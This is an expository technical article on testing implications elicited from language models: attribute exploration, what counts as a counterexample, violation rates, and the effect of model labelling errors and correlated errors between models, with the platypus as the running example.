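# Searching for counterexamples to implications elicited from language models

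## What is an implication elicited from a language model?

An implication is a claim that everything with certain properties also has certain others, such as "every mammal bears live young" or "every request for help with a weapon gets a refusal". Researchers can question a language model about a subject to compile a list of implications that its answers support, short enough for a person to read and exact enough for a computer to draw conclusions from. An elicited implication is any claim on that list, whether it comes from the model's direct confirmation or from a procedure that combines its answers about single cases.

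The catch is that a model can affirm an implication that has exceptions, including exceptions it labels correctly as soon as somebody names them.

### Objects, attributes and counterexamples

The vocabulary comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics for tables of yes-or-no facts. Ignatov (2017), in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*, dates it to Rudolf Wille's work in the early 1980s. An *object* can be anything that somebody can label: a species, a disease, a described situation. An *attribute* is a property that an object either has or lacks. Put the objects in rows and the attributes in columns, mark a cross wherever an object has an attribute, and the result is a *formal context*. Ignatov's teaching example has triangles and rectangles in the rows. Felde and Stumme (2021), in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with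 Multiple Experts*, use the bus and tram lines at a station in Kassel, with times of day as the attributes. A small context about animals looks like this:

| | mammal | bears live young | has a backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | × | × | × |
| pigeon | | | × |
| honeybee | | | |

The objects here are species, so "bears live young" means that the females do. (No male dog ever has.)

An *implication*, written A → B, claims that every object with all the attributes in A also has all the attributes in B. A is the *premise* and B the *conclusion*. To check one against a table, collect the rows that have everything in A; the usual notation for this set of rows is A′. Then list the attributes that all those rows share, written A″. The implication holds in the table exactly when

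B ⊆ A″.

If A is "mammal", the only row with a cross in that column is the dog. The dog has all three attributes, so "mammal → bears live young" holds in this table, though a single row is weak support. When no row satisfies the premise, there is no support at all, yet every conclusion holds because no row can be a counterexample.

A *counterexample* to A → B is an object that has every attribute in A but lacks at least one in B. The running example will be "mammal → bears live young", whose counterexamples are the egg-laying monotremes (the platypus and the echidnas).

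### Attribute exploration

Many implications that hold in a table of three animals are false of animals in general. Attribute exploration, which Felde and Stumme credit to Bernhard Ganter, separates the true implications from the false ones by questioning an expert. The procedure keeps a table of known objects and a list of accepted implications. At each step it picks an implication that holds in the current table but does not follow from the list, and asks the expert whether it holds in the whole domain. The expert either confirms the implication, which is then added to the list, or rejects it by supplying a counterexample, which is added to the table as a new row. The process stops when every possible implication over the chosen attributes either follows from the list or fails in some row.

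A complete run takes four questions if it starts from the table above with an empty list and the expert knows some zoology. In the usual version of the procedure, each question is about the largest conclusion that the table allows.

1. *Mammal → bears live young, has a backbone?* Only the dog stands behind this. The expert rejects it and names the platypus, which has a backbone but lays eggs. The platypus becomes a new row.
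2. *Mammal → has a backbone?* The dog and the platypus still have this in common. The expert confirms it, and the list gets its first entry.
3. *Bears live young → mammal, has a backbone?* Again the dog is the only support. The expert names the scorpion, which bears live young and has neither of the other attributes.
4. *Bears live young, has a backbone → mammal?* The expert names the guppy, a live-bearing fish.

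No questions remain, because every other possible implication either follows from the accepted rule or has a counterexample among the animals. For example, "mammal, bears live young → has a backbone" follows from the rule, and the pigeon is a counterexample to "has a backbone → mammal". The process ends with six animals and one implication.

According to Borchmann (2018), in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration*, the procedure terminates if the set of attributes is finite and the expert behaves properly. Every implication the expert would confirm then follows from the final list, which is as short as possible, and every other implication has a counterexample in the final table. In the worst case, however, the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the final list. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018) point this out in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn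 envelopes from queries* and propose a version that needs fewer questions and relies partly on random sampling.

The guarantee depends heavily on the expert "behaving properly". Borchmann's definition of an expert has two conditions. When the expert rejects an implication, it must supply an object whose attributes satisfy the premise but not the conclusion. And no counterexample it supplies, for any question, may violate an implication it confirms. It follows that an expert that confirms some implications also confirms everything they entail, so the procedure can skip entailed questions. Felde and Stumme say more bluntly that the basic version needs an expert that can answer any question about the domain correctly.

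### When the expert is a language model

A language model is an attractive expert because it is cheap and never tires of being asked. It does not meet Borchmann's conditions.

We can ask a language model directly whether every mammal bears live young, or we can ask, for each animal, whether it is a mammal and whether it bears live young. The model's answer about one object and one attribute is an *object-level label*. Nothing in how a language model works forces its object-level labels to agree with its answer about the general rule that every mammal bears live young. It may affirm the rule in one conversation, then contradict it in the next when it labels the platypus a mammal and denies that the platypus bears live young.

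Most current models will probably mention the platypus unprompted, so the running example is easier than the real problem. A rule about rare diseases or tenancy law, whose exceptions few people have written about, would better illustrate the problem.

The basic check for a mismatch is to apply the rule a model states and see whether this reproduces the model's own classification. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) did this with GPT-4, which had to work out a classification rule from a sequence of object sets, state the rule in words, and classify the objects in an unlabelled set. The researchers made this check because nothing guarantees that a model's account of its behaviour has any connection with the process that produced the behaviour.

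Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, ran a similar comparison on a larger scale, with rules about conduct instead of rules about animals. Four models described their own safety policy for each of 45 categories of harmful request. What Mittal calls an absolute policy, that the model refuses every request in a category, is an implication in the present sense. Mittal then sent the models actual requests in fresh conversations, without reminding them of the policy, and scored how often the response matched the stated policy. The average ranged from about 0.25 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.80 for o4-mini, a reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B had claimed absolute refusal in 36 of the 45 categories, but in those its behaviour matched the claim only about a fifth of the time. One weakness is that o4-mini's higher score excludes 13 categories for which it gave no policy definite enough to test.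 Another weakness is that DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, also sorted the stated policies into types. Sorting errors could shift some scores, but they are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

A model might be more consistent about facts, such as whether an animal is a mammal, than about its own conduct, such as refusing a request. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, offer evidence closer to the mammal case. They asked twelve models to rate general statements such as "Ducks lay eggs", and separately to rate how likely it is that a single duck lays eggs. They also asked how strongly the property points to the kind, for example how likely a bird is to be a duck if it lays eggs. On 64 statements that ascribe a feature to a kind, these two ratings together explained between 3% and 42% of the variation in each model's acceptance of the general statement,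 compared with 55% for people. Some of the shortfall is noise, because each model gave one whole-number rating per item while the human ratings are averages over many participants. Even so, a model's judgment of a general statement evidently isn't a tally of its expectations about individuals.

The wording is part of the explanation. "Mammals bear live young" is what linguists call a *generic*, a general statement without "all" or "most", and generics allow exceptions. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although very few mosquitoes do. Most of the larger models that Abassy and colleagues tested reject "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although being right-handed is common. So a yes to the generic is no evidence for the implication, which contains "every", and a question meant to elicit an implication should include that word.

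That helps less than one would hope, because people tend to interpret a universal statement as the generic it resembles. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes psychological experiments in which participants accepted "all ducks lay eggs" about half the time. Participants who had just judged that male ducks do not lay eggs still accepted it on almost 20% of trials. Allaway and colleagues found the same tendency in language models, and supplying exceptions did not entirely remove it. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models on inferences from generics and report that most either treated generics as universal statements or failed to distinguish conclusions that hold by default from conclusions that hold strictly. The models in both studies are old by now, and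 newer ones may be more careful with quantifiers, but models learn from text written by people, who share this confusion.

A language model might also confirm a false rule for a simpler reason. An expert needs only one object to reject an implication but has to rule out every possible counterexample to confirm it, and in practice a model confirms when no exception came up while it was producing the answer. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (Hanika and Zumbrägel, 2017), which had groups of human specialists in mind, calls it impractical to expect an expert to be aware of all possible counterexamples and defines a weaker kind of expert, the *pre-expert*. A pre-expert's counterexamples are genuine, but its acceptance of an implication does not show that the implication holds. A language model's acceptances are best read in the same way. Its rejections are less reliable than a pre-expert's,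 because the object it names may not have the attributes the model ascribes to it.

Labels for single cases are therefore easier to get. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) built their extraction method around this in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*. They asked BERT-family models only to label single cases, and tested whole sets of rules on random batches.

### What one wrong confirmation does

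Suppose the expert in the run above had not thought of the platypus and had answered yes to question 1. The accepted list now contains "mammal → bears live young, has a backbone". The procedure skips question 2, since its answer follows from the list. It asks questions 3 and 4 as before, and the expert gives the scorpion and the guppy as counterexamples. Neither question can add the platypus, because a counterexample to either must bear live young. The procedure stops after three questions and outputs five animals and one implication, which look as complete as the correct output.

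Accepting a false implication does more damage when there are more attributes. Suppose the table also has the column "hatches from an egg". Almost anybody would notice the error if asked whether every mammal that hatches from an egg bears live young, but the expert will not be asked, because the answer already follows from the accepted implication that all mammals bear live young. The same happens with any implication that has the same conclusion and adds attributes to the premise. False conclusions also arise by chaining. If the expert has accepted that animals which bear live young do not incubate eggs, the list now entails that no mammal incubates eggs, and no question about incubating mammals will follow.

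Skipping entailed questions greatly reduces the number that a competent expert has to answer. If the expert is fallible, skipping them also keeps an early mistake from being corrected, because the questions that follow from the mistake are never asked. Felde and Stumme observe that sets of implications are fragile in any case, since a small change in the underlying data can produce a very different set.

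Hanika and Zumbrägel give a repair for when a counterexample turns up later. Let A → B be the bad rule and C the set of attributes that the counterexample has. The repair replaces the rule with A → B ∩ C, which keeps the part of the conclusion that the counterexample does not refute. Then, for each attribute m that the counterexample lacks, it adds the rule A ∪ {m} → B. With the platypus as the counterexample and "can fly" among the attributes, the repair cuts "mammal → bears live young, has a backbone" down to "mammal → has a backbone" and restores "mammal, can fly → bears live young, has a backbone", which is true because the flying mammals are bats. There can be a great many restored rules, and although the platypus does not refute them, no expert has confirmed them individually, since the expert was not asked about them separately while the bad rule stood.

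In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) use a small language model that can consult documents as the expert. They treat accepted implications as provisional and log later conflicts, but don't fully retract the rules involved.

Either way, the repair requires a counterexample. The procedure no longer includes the questions most likely to produce one, so someone has to search for it outside the procedure.

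### The violation rate

One platypus is enough to refute "every mammal bears live young", but outside mathematics a single counterexample seldom settles whether a rule is worth keeping. Rules about animals, illnesses or requests nearly always have some exception, and a rule that fails once in a thousand cases may be worth keeping, unlike one that fails once in three. Borchmann and colleagues make a related remark about exploration: an exact set of implications for a real-world domain is rarely useful, because special cases can make the rules artificial.

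So one wants to know how often the rule fails, and "how often" needs a population. The *reference distribution* is the stated population of objects, together with how frequently each occurs in it. The *violation rate* of A → B is then the share of objects satisfying the premise that fail the conclusion:

violation rate = P(x fails B | x satisfies A), with x drawn from the reference distribution.

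The calculation includes only objects that satisfy the premise. A pigeon is not evidence for or against a rule about mammals, and counting pigeons in the denominator would make any such rule look better than it is. Earlier work on whether a model's beliefs are consistent uses a closely related measure, which the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes as the share of applicable constraints that the model's beliefs violate. A constraint "if P then P′" applies to a thing only if the model believes that the thing is P.

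The violation rate can change a great deal with the population, so a rate quoted without its reference distribution means very little. There are five living species of monotreme among roughly 6,500 living species of mammal, so if every species counts equally, the violation rate of the running example is about 0.08%. In a zoo guide that covers eighty mammals, one of them the platypus, it is 1.25%. Mittal's study shows the same dependence with real measurements. Llama-3.3-70B refused 56% of the harmful prompts in their original wording and 19% of the reworded versions, so a policy of refusing them all fails on 44% of the original prompts and 81% of the reworded ones.

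Estimating the violation rate requires objects that were not used to produce the implication. Attribute exploration proposes only implications that hold in its current table, so when it proposes one, the violation rate among the table's rows is zero, however many mammals violate it. A *held-out sample*, which consists of objects drawn at random from the reference distribution and not used to elicit the implication, avoids this problem.

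Drawing a random sample, labeling each object and counting the failures works when exceptions are common. But more than 90% of random samples of 100 mammal species would include no monotremes. Asking which mammals lay eggs quickly turns up the platypus and the four species of echidna. Every candidate in this search is a counterexample, yet the rule still holds for more than 99.9% of mammal species. What does a deliberate search find that a random sample misses, and what can one still say about the violation rate after such a search?

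## When does an object count as a counterexample?

The platypus makes an easy counterexample because nobody disputes that it exists, that it is a mammal or that it lays eggs. Most of what a search turns up is less clear-cut, so anyone who wants to count violations has to decide beforehand which candidates qualify. An object counts as a counterexample to A → B if it meets four conditions:

1. *It belongs to the domain.* If the objects are living animal species, an extinct egg-layer does not count. Neither does a particular dog that never has puppies, because that dog is not a species.
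2. *It has every attribute in the premise.* The platypus is not a counterexample to "mammal, can fly → bears live young", because it cannot fly.
3. *It lacks at least one attribute in the conclusion.* There has to be some reason to think that the attribute is absent. Having no information about it is not enough.
4. *Its labels stay the same when somebody rewords the questions.*

Rewording a question helps check the model's labels, but it doesn't affect whether an object is a counterexample, since a platypus lays eggs regardless of how the question is worded. The check is necessary because a model's answers depend on wording more than its average scores suggest. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions, each in several equivalent wordings and with output randomness switched off. Average accuracy usually changed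 by five percentage points or less. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the answer to the original wording differed from the majority answer across wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings produced conflicting answers. Human annotators judged 92% to 98% of the rewordings they checked to be equivalent, so changes in meaning can explain some of the conflict but probably not most of it. The newest models in the study were from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 generation, and current models may well be more consistent.

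A reworded question has to keep the original meaning. To double-check "Does it bear live young?", "Does the female give birth to live offspring?" is safer than "Does it lay eggs?", because an animal can both lay eggs and bear live young, as the Australian skink *Saiphos equalis* does. Each question should also have its own conversation that doesn't mention the rule, because earlier sentences can sway the answer.

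### The model's labels and the facts

The conditions don't specify where an object's labels come from. The *internal standard* uses the model's own labels, so a counterexample shows that the stated rule misdescribes how the model labels objects. The *external standard* uses labels based on the facts, as far as anyone can establish them, so a counterexample shows that the rule is false.

The two standards can disagree in both directions, and the platypus alone can show this. A second rule, "every mammal produces milk", is true if we again go by the females of each species. The platypus produces milk but has no nipples (the milk seeps out through the skin), so a model could plausibly answer that it doesn't produce milk.

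| Rule | The model's labels for the platypus | Counterexample by the model's labels? | Counterexample by the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mammal bears live young | mammal, does not bear live young | yes | yes |
| Every mammal bears live young | mammal, bears live young (wrong) | no | yes |
| Every mammal produces milk | mammal, produces no milk (wrong) | yes | no |
| Every mammal produces milk | mammal, produces milk | no | no |

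If a model states that all mammals bear live young and also wrongly labels the platypus as bearing live young, its answers are consistent but false. A search that relies on the model's labels will miss this counterexample, and only an outside source can reveal the mistake.

The wrong label about milk has the opposite effect and makes the search report a violation of a true rule. That report is still useful to someone who wants to predict the model's answers, because it shows that those answers do not always follow the rule. But someone studying mammals learns only that one label is unreliable.

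The model might also label "the platypus is a mammal" as false. The platypus then fails the premise under the model's labels and is excluded from the calculation.

A list of implications meant to describe a model's picture of a subject should be tested by the internal standard, and one meant for use as knowledge about the subject should be tested by the external standard. Rules about a model's own conduct are a special case, because the relevant facts are the model's own responses. When Mittal compared stated refusal policies with actual responses, the responses determined whether a policy had been violated, regardless of the model's opinion about whether it would refuse. Human and model judges can disagree about whether a response amounts to a refusal, so a violation rate should come with a note of who or what labelled the responses.

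### Borderline, invented and half-known objects

Some objects are borderline cases of the premise. *Morganucodon*, a shrew-like animal that lived about 200 million years ago, is a mammal by some definitions and only a close relative of the mammals by others. It probably laid eggs, so if the domain includes fossils, whether it violates the rule depends on the definition of "mammal". Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024), in *Know your exceptions*, distinguish vague knowledge, where the borders of a concept are not fixed, from uncertain knowledge, where the borders are clear but the justification is incomplete. More zoological evidence would settle whether *Morganucodon* laid eggs, but whether to call it a mammal is a choice of definition. That choice should be made before the search, so that the searcher can't pick whichever definition yields a violation.

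A language model asked for a counterexample can name an animal that does not exist, which does not refute a rule about real animals. An invented case can count, however, when the rule covers possible cases as well as actual ones. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models had to produce a concrete, realistic scenario that a proposed definition would misclassify. The scenario need not have happened, because a definition is supposed to fit any case that could arise. Invented requests can also be counterexamples to a rule about how a model responds to requests. A request that a tester makes up becomes a real request when the tester sends it, although it may be far from typical of what users send.

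Unknown attributes need more care, because a gap in the evidence can easily be mistaken for a missing attribute. Yang and Lee had their small language model decide from retrieved texts whether a rare disease has a certain symptom, and they treated unsupported or ambiguous evidence as a "no". Suppose the rule is that every disease with ataxia, cerebellar atrophy and tremor also involves slurred speech. If a short description establishes the first three symptoms but does not mention speech, the disease looks like a counterexample. If the description instead omits a symptom in the premise, such as tremor, the same policy hides a counterexample, because the disease seems to fall outside the rule. This problem mattered in their setting, because the model's labels agreed only moderately with the curated medical annotations. F1 scores, which penalise both missed and spurious symptoms, were between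 0.29 and 0.52 in runs that started from ten symptoms.

Formal concept analysis has a tidier solution. Felde and Stumme (2019), in *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts*, build on earlier work by Burmeister and Holzer in which a cell of the table can contain a cross, a blank or a question mark. For an object g, let g□ be the attributes that it certainly has, and g◊ the attributes that it has or may have. Then g is certainly a counterexample to A → B when

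A ⊆ g□ and B ⊄ g◊,

that is, when it definitely has the whole premise and definitely lacks something in the conclusion. It is possibly a counterexample when A ⊆ g◊ and B ⊄ g□, provided that A and B have no attribute in common. In Felde and Stumme's example about Olympic sports, somebody knows that taekwondo has women-only events but not how many events it has. Taekwondo is then a possible counterexample to "has women-only events → has at least five events", but not a certain one.

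Borchmann points out that a partial description of an object is enough to reject an implication, as long as what is known contradicts it. We can reject "mammal → bears live young" without knowing whether the platypus has teeth. When unknown attributes could determine whether an object is a counterexample, we can only give a range for the violation rate. If 3 of 1,000 mammals certainly lack the conclusion and 20 more are unknown, the violation rate in the sample is between 0.3% and 2.3%.

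### Exceptions that speakers tolerate

The rule so far has been strict, but people more often make generalisations like "birds fly", which they don't withdraw because penguins can't. Sacco and colleagues separate three ways in which a generalisation and a case can clash. The case may refute the generalisation, as when Bob drives to a school that supposedly can be reached only by bus or train. The case may instead be faulty, as when Alice has the same ID number as another student because of a clerical mistake. They use "exception" only for the third kind, in which both are right, as when students have no salary but Eve, a PhD student, has a bursary.

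A penguin is a counterexample to "every bird flies", which makes a claim about each bird, but not to the generic "birds fly", which is about birds as a kind and means roughly that they typically fly. Someone who believes that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, and still believe that birds fly. Someone who starts from "every bird flies" must instead give up either that rule or the claim that Tweety is a bird.

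Rewriting a generic as a strict rule with a list of exceptions rarely works. It works for "mammals bear live young", because "every mammal except the monotremes bears live young" is true of all living species. But for most generalisations, as Sacco and colleagues argue, nobody can be sure that the list is complete, and a single omission makes the rule false. A catch-all clause, as in "carnivorans eat meat except those that do not", avoids this problem but leaves the rule with almost no content.

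The platypus therefore shows that a model's answers are inconsistent only if the model affirmed the strict rule. If it affirmed the generic statement, its answers are compatible, and the mistake was recording the generic as A → B.

There are several ways to find out which of the two a model affirmed, none of them conclusive:

- One can look at what the model is willing to deduce. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked their 28 models whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", and then asked again with "All cats are cute". The correct answers are no and yes. For inferences of this simple form, the models said yes about 75% of the time in both versions, so on average the word "all" made no difference. Models that said yes more often to one version tended to do so to the other as well, which suggests that a general readiness to say yes explains part of the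 result.
- One can look at how far the model extends a new property. Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, told models that can process images that all bears, bears, or some bears have a certain hormone, and asked whether a particular bear has it. Only two of the ten models passed preliminary tests of recognising the animals and understanding "all" and "some". Both extended the property most readily from "all bears", less from "bears" and least from "some bears", as four-year-old children do. So at least some models distinguish a generic from a universal statement.
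- With access to a model's probabilities, one can put "all", "most" or "some" in front of the generic and see which version makes the property most probable. Abassy and colleagues did this with six small models and found that the best-fitting word follows how common the property is. That is informative about frequency, but a property with very rare exceptions might still go best with "all".

The most direct approach is to ask the model whether there is an exception, as in "Is there any mammal species, however unusual, that does not bear live young?" If the model answers no, it is committed to the strict rule, while a yes shows that it had earlier agreed at most to the generic claim that mammals bear live young.

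Showing the model an exception and seeing whether it drops the rule may not be an equally good test. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tried this on seven open models that are now long out of date. They took generics that a model had accepted, such as "Birds fly", added an exception, such as "Penguins don't fly", and asked again. Some were everyday generics from an existing collection, with automatically generated exceptions, and others had a placeholder, as in "Birds have property P". All seven models agreed significantly less often after the exception, and four no longer agreed with any of the placeholder generics.

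Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' dropping of the generic as in line with human reasoning, which is odd, because they also say that people keep the generic when they hear of an exception. One would expect a reader to drop "birds fly" after an exception if they took it to mean "every bird flies". But the control conditions cast doubt on whether the models read it even that way. Agreement also fell after a supporting example ("Owls fly"), and it fell below 50% for four of the seven models on the everyday statements after an irrelevant one ("Hoes can be used to cut grass"). Much of the effect may be a reaction to any extra sentence. Repeating the question could also invite a change of answer, although a version that asked only once, after the example, gave similar results.

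Kirkpatrick and Sterken's later tests with more capable models include a related problem: if heavy blocks are on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A may be an exception, is B on the table? The 28 models gave the expected yes 62% of the time on average, and most of the strongest did well. But the researchers read wrong answers from three models that had reasoned step by step, and some of those answers explicitly treated exceptions as counterexamples. A model's reaction to an exception therefore reveals little about how to interpret its agreement with the rule.

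### False counterexamples from label errors

Even with a strict rule and clear definitions, some labels will be wrong. Suppose an implication is true and we test it on 1,000 objects that satisfy the premise. If the model wrongly labels 2% of them as failing to satisfy the conclusion, the test produces about 20 false counterexamples and an apparent violation rate of 2%, although the true rate is zero.

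More generally, let v be the true violation rate, e the share of conforming objects that the model labels as violations, and m the share of real violations that it labels as conforming. Then

apparent violation rate = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)e.

When violations are rare, most apparent counterexamples are errors. A random sample of 1,000 living mammal species contains on average 0.8 monotremes. At the same 2% error rate, even if no monotremes were missed, fewer than 4% of the apparent counterexamples to "every mammal bears live young" would be genuine.

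Errors about the premise add to the problem, especially when the premise is rare. If 100 of 10,000 objects satisfy the premise and the model wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, it adds 99 objects to the test cases. Nearly half of the test cases then don't satisfy the premise, and there is no reason to expect those objects to have the attributes in the conclusion.

A search that maximizes the number of violations it finds will collect these errors, because it selects objects by their labels, and a wrong label that signals a violation looks the same as a right one. If the rule is true, every hit is an error, and a more efficient search only finds the errors faster. The search also tends to concentrate where errors are common. Suppose that 9 of the 20 errors above are among 900 familiar species and 11 are among 100 obscure ones. A search that shifts toward the species that have produced more hits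 will end up concentrating on the obscure ones, where its hit rate will be 11% instead of 2%, without finding any real exceptions.

Asking the model again in different words would remove only some of the false counterexamples, because its errors across wordings are not independent. If they were, and each had a probability of 2%, the answers to three wordings would all be wrong for only 8 objects in a million. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, put finance questions to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in many variants, including paraphrases, translations and reordered answer options. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across variants, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Nearly half of all errors would therefore remain even if we accepted only answers that were the same in every variant. If labels for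 animals behaved like answers about finance, which is uncertain, about 9 of the 20 false counterexamples would remain.

Asking again is still useful, because inconsistent answers were much more likely to be wrong than consistent ones. But it misses errors that the model repeats every time, and these may make up a larger share of errors as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 further answers to each question that a model had got wrong. Errors that varied between answers became much rarer in larger models, but errors that recurred in all 15 did not. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that switching on a model's reasoning mode makes wrong answers rarer but makes two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. The increase in matching matters mainly for open-ended or multiple-choice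 questions, because wrong yes-or-no labels always match.

Asking a second model is a better check than rewording the question a fourth time, if the two models make different mistakes. In Tan and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer to some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated that mistake on fewer than 10% of them. The mistakes of more recent models seem less independent. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors about 3.5 times as often as chance would predict. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), three leading models from different companies judged which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

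A standard formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the three models in Hossain and colleagues' study, with ρ = 0.56, this gives 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained 2.2 for nine models from seven families, and because the formula approaches 1/ρ as k grows, further models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6. Kohli's figure may be too pessimistic for labels of plain facts. The correct answer there was the majority view of 100 annotators about how two sentences are related, and some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation considerably, but the weak models make more errors of their own.

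This all applies to the external standard. By the internal standard, a mistake that the model repeats in every wording of a question counts as the model's label. If the model always labels the platypus as not producing milk, the platypus is a counterexample to the milk rule as a description of that model. Only unstable labels are errors by this standard, and rewording the question is the right way to find them.

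For the external standard, it is better to check apparent counterexamples against a source that does not share the model's mistakes, such as a reference work or a specialist. Looking up 20 apparent counterexamples is much less work than looking up all 1,000 species. But this check only removes false counterexamples. If the model has wrongly labelled the platypus as bearing live young, the platypus is not among the 20, so the check misses it.

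## What can a random held-out sample show?

If the labels can be trusted, the simplest test of an implication is to draw objects at random from the reference distribution, keep those that satisfy the premise, and count how many of them fail the conclusion. If n objects satisfy the premise and k of those fail the conclusion, the estimate of the violation rate is

k / n.

After discarding the objects that fail the premise, we still have a random sample of the objects that the rule is about. The estimate is easy to interpret when k, the number of counterexamples, is large, but harder when k = 0, which is common because people rarely test rules that fail often.

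### When the sample contains no violation

A sample without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is v, then n relevant objects contain no violation with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a random sample of n held-out cases contains no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is close to 3/n once n is larger than about 30. Any rate above the bound would produce at least one violation in more than 95% of such samples.

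| Relevant objects, none of them a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Only objects that satisfy the premise count towards n. Suppose somebody labels 10,000 random objects and finds no violation of a rule whose premise rate is 0.1%. Only about 10 of those objects satisfy the premise, so the bound on the rule's violation rate is about 26%. It is easy to put 10,000 into the formula by mistake, which gives 0.03%. That figure is a correct bound on a different quantity, the share of *all* objects that are counterexamples. Dividing it by the premise rate gives 30%, roughly the same as the 26% bound.

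The bound also depends on how many relevant objects the sample happens to contain. When a sample contains 10 on average, the actual number usually lies between 4 and 17. The bound is 53% with 4 and 16% with 17. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 relevant objects, which at this premise rate means labelling 300,000 objects in total.

The formula also assumes that the labels identify every violation in the sample. If they miss a share m of the violations, the bound must be divided by 1 − m, so a 26% bound becomes 52% when the labels miss half of them.

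### Counting species and counting mentions

For "mammal → bears live young", we can draw from a list of mammals, so every object satisfies the premise. But exceptions are rare. The July version of the American Society of Mammalogists' *The Mammal Diversity Database* (2026) lists 6,791 living species. Five of them lay eggs, so the violation rate is about 0.07%.

The probability that 200 different species drawn at random include no monotreme is about

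(1 − 200/6,791)⁵ ≈ 0.86.

Most people who ran this test would see 200 live-bearing mammals and correctly report that the violation rate is at most 1.5%, a rate that would allow for about 100 egg-laying species. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one monotreme, they would have to label about 3,060 species, or 45% of all living mammal species.

These figures give every species equal weight. If the reference distribution is instead mentions of mammals in text, a few famous species dominate. *Quantifying research interests in 7,521 mammalian species with h-index* (Tam, Lagisz and colleagues, 2022) measured how much attention scientific papers pay to each species. A species' h-index is the largest number h such that h papers about it have at least h citations each. The median was 2. Thirty-four species had an h-index of 100 or more, while 2,426 species, almost a third, had an h-index of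 zero.

The platypus is far better known than most mammals, so weighting by mentions should raise the violation rate of the running example. Suppose, for illustration, that one mention in 200 refers to a monotreme. The violation rate is then 0.5%, about seven times the rate by species, and a random sample of 200 mentions misses the monotremes only 37% of the time. For other rules, weighting by mentions would lower the rate. A rule that failed for exactly those 2,426 neglected species would have a violation rate of 32% by species and probably close to zero by mentions.

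The right distribution depends on what the sample is for. Someone who wants to know how often a rule will mislead people asking about animals should weight by mentions, while someone who wants to fill gaps in a species database should weight by species. If a language model is asked for "200 random mammals", its list probably matches neither distribution.

### Testing a whole list with a random batch

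The same reasoning applies to a whole list of rules. In attribute exploration, an expert judges one implication at a time, but another family of learning procedures tests everything learned so far at once. These procedures go back to Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), which distinguishes several kinds of question a learner can ask a teacher.

In a *membership query*, the learner asks about a single case. In Angluin's example, the learner is trying to work out which poker hands beat which. It asks whether a particular hand with a pair of twos beats a particular hand with a pair of jacks, and the teacher answers no. In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents a complete hypothesis, such as a full set of rules for ranking hands, and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, here two hands that the rules rank wrongly.

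Membership queries are usually easy to answer, but equivalence queries rarely are. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) discusses a program that reads files in some format. Anyone can run the program on a file to see whether it accepts that file, but there is no comparable way to check whether a description of *all* acceptable files is right. A language model, unlike the program, will answer when asked whether a list of rules is correct, but a yes is weak evidence, for the same reason that its yes to a single rule is.

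To get around this, Angluin replaces the equivalence query with a random batch of membership queries. The learner draws cases at random and compares the teacher's answer on each with its hypothesis's prediction. If they disagree on a case, that case is a counterexample, and the learner revises its hypothesis. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses this method instead of searching a neural network's internal state, so that the procedure works with any system that gives yes-or-no answers.

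How large does the batch have to be? Let ε be the share of cases on which we are prepared to let the final hypothesis be wrong, and δ the risk we accept of ending up with a worse one. Angluin's formula for the i-th batch is

qᵢ = ⌈(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)⌉.

The derivation uses the same calculation as the zero-violation bound. If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of cases, q random draws all miss the errors with probability less than (1 − ε)^q. Every test is another chance to stop too early, so the batches grow to keep the risk from the i-th test to at most δ/2ⁱ. These risks add up to less than δ.

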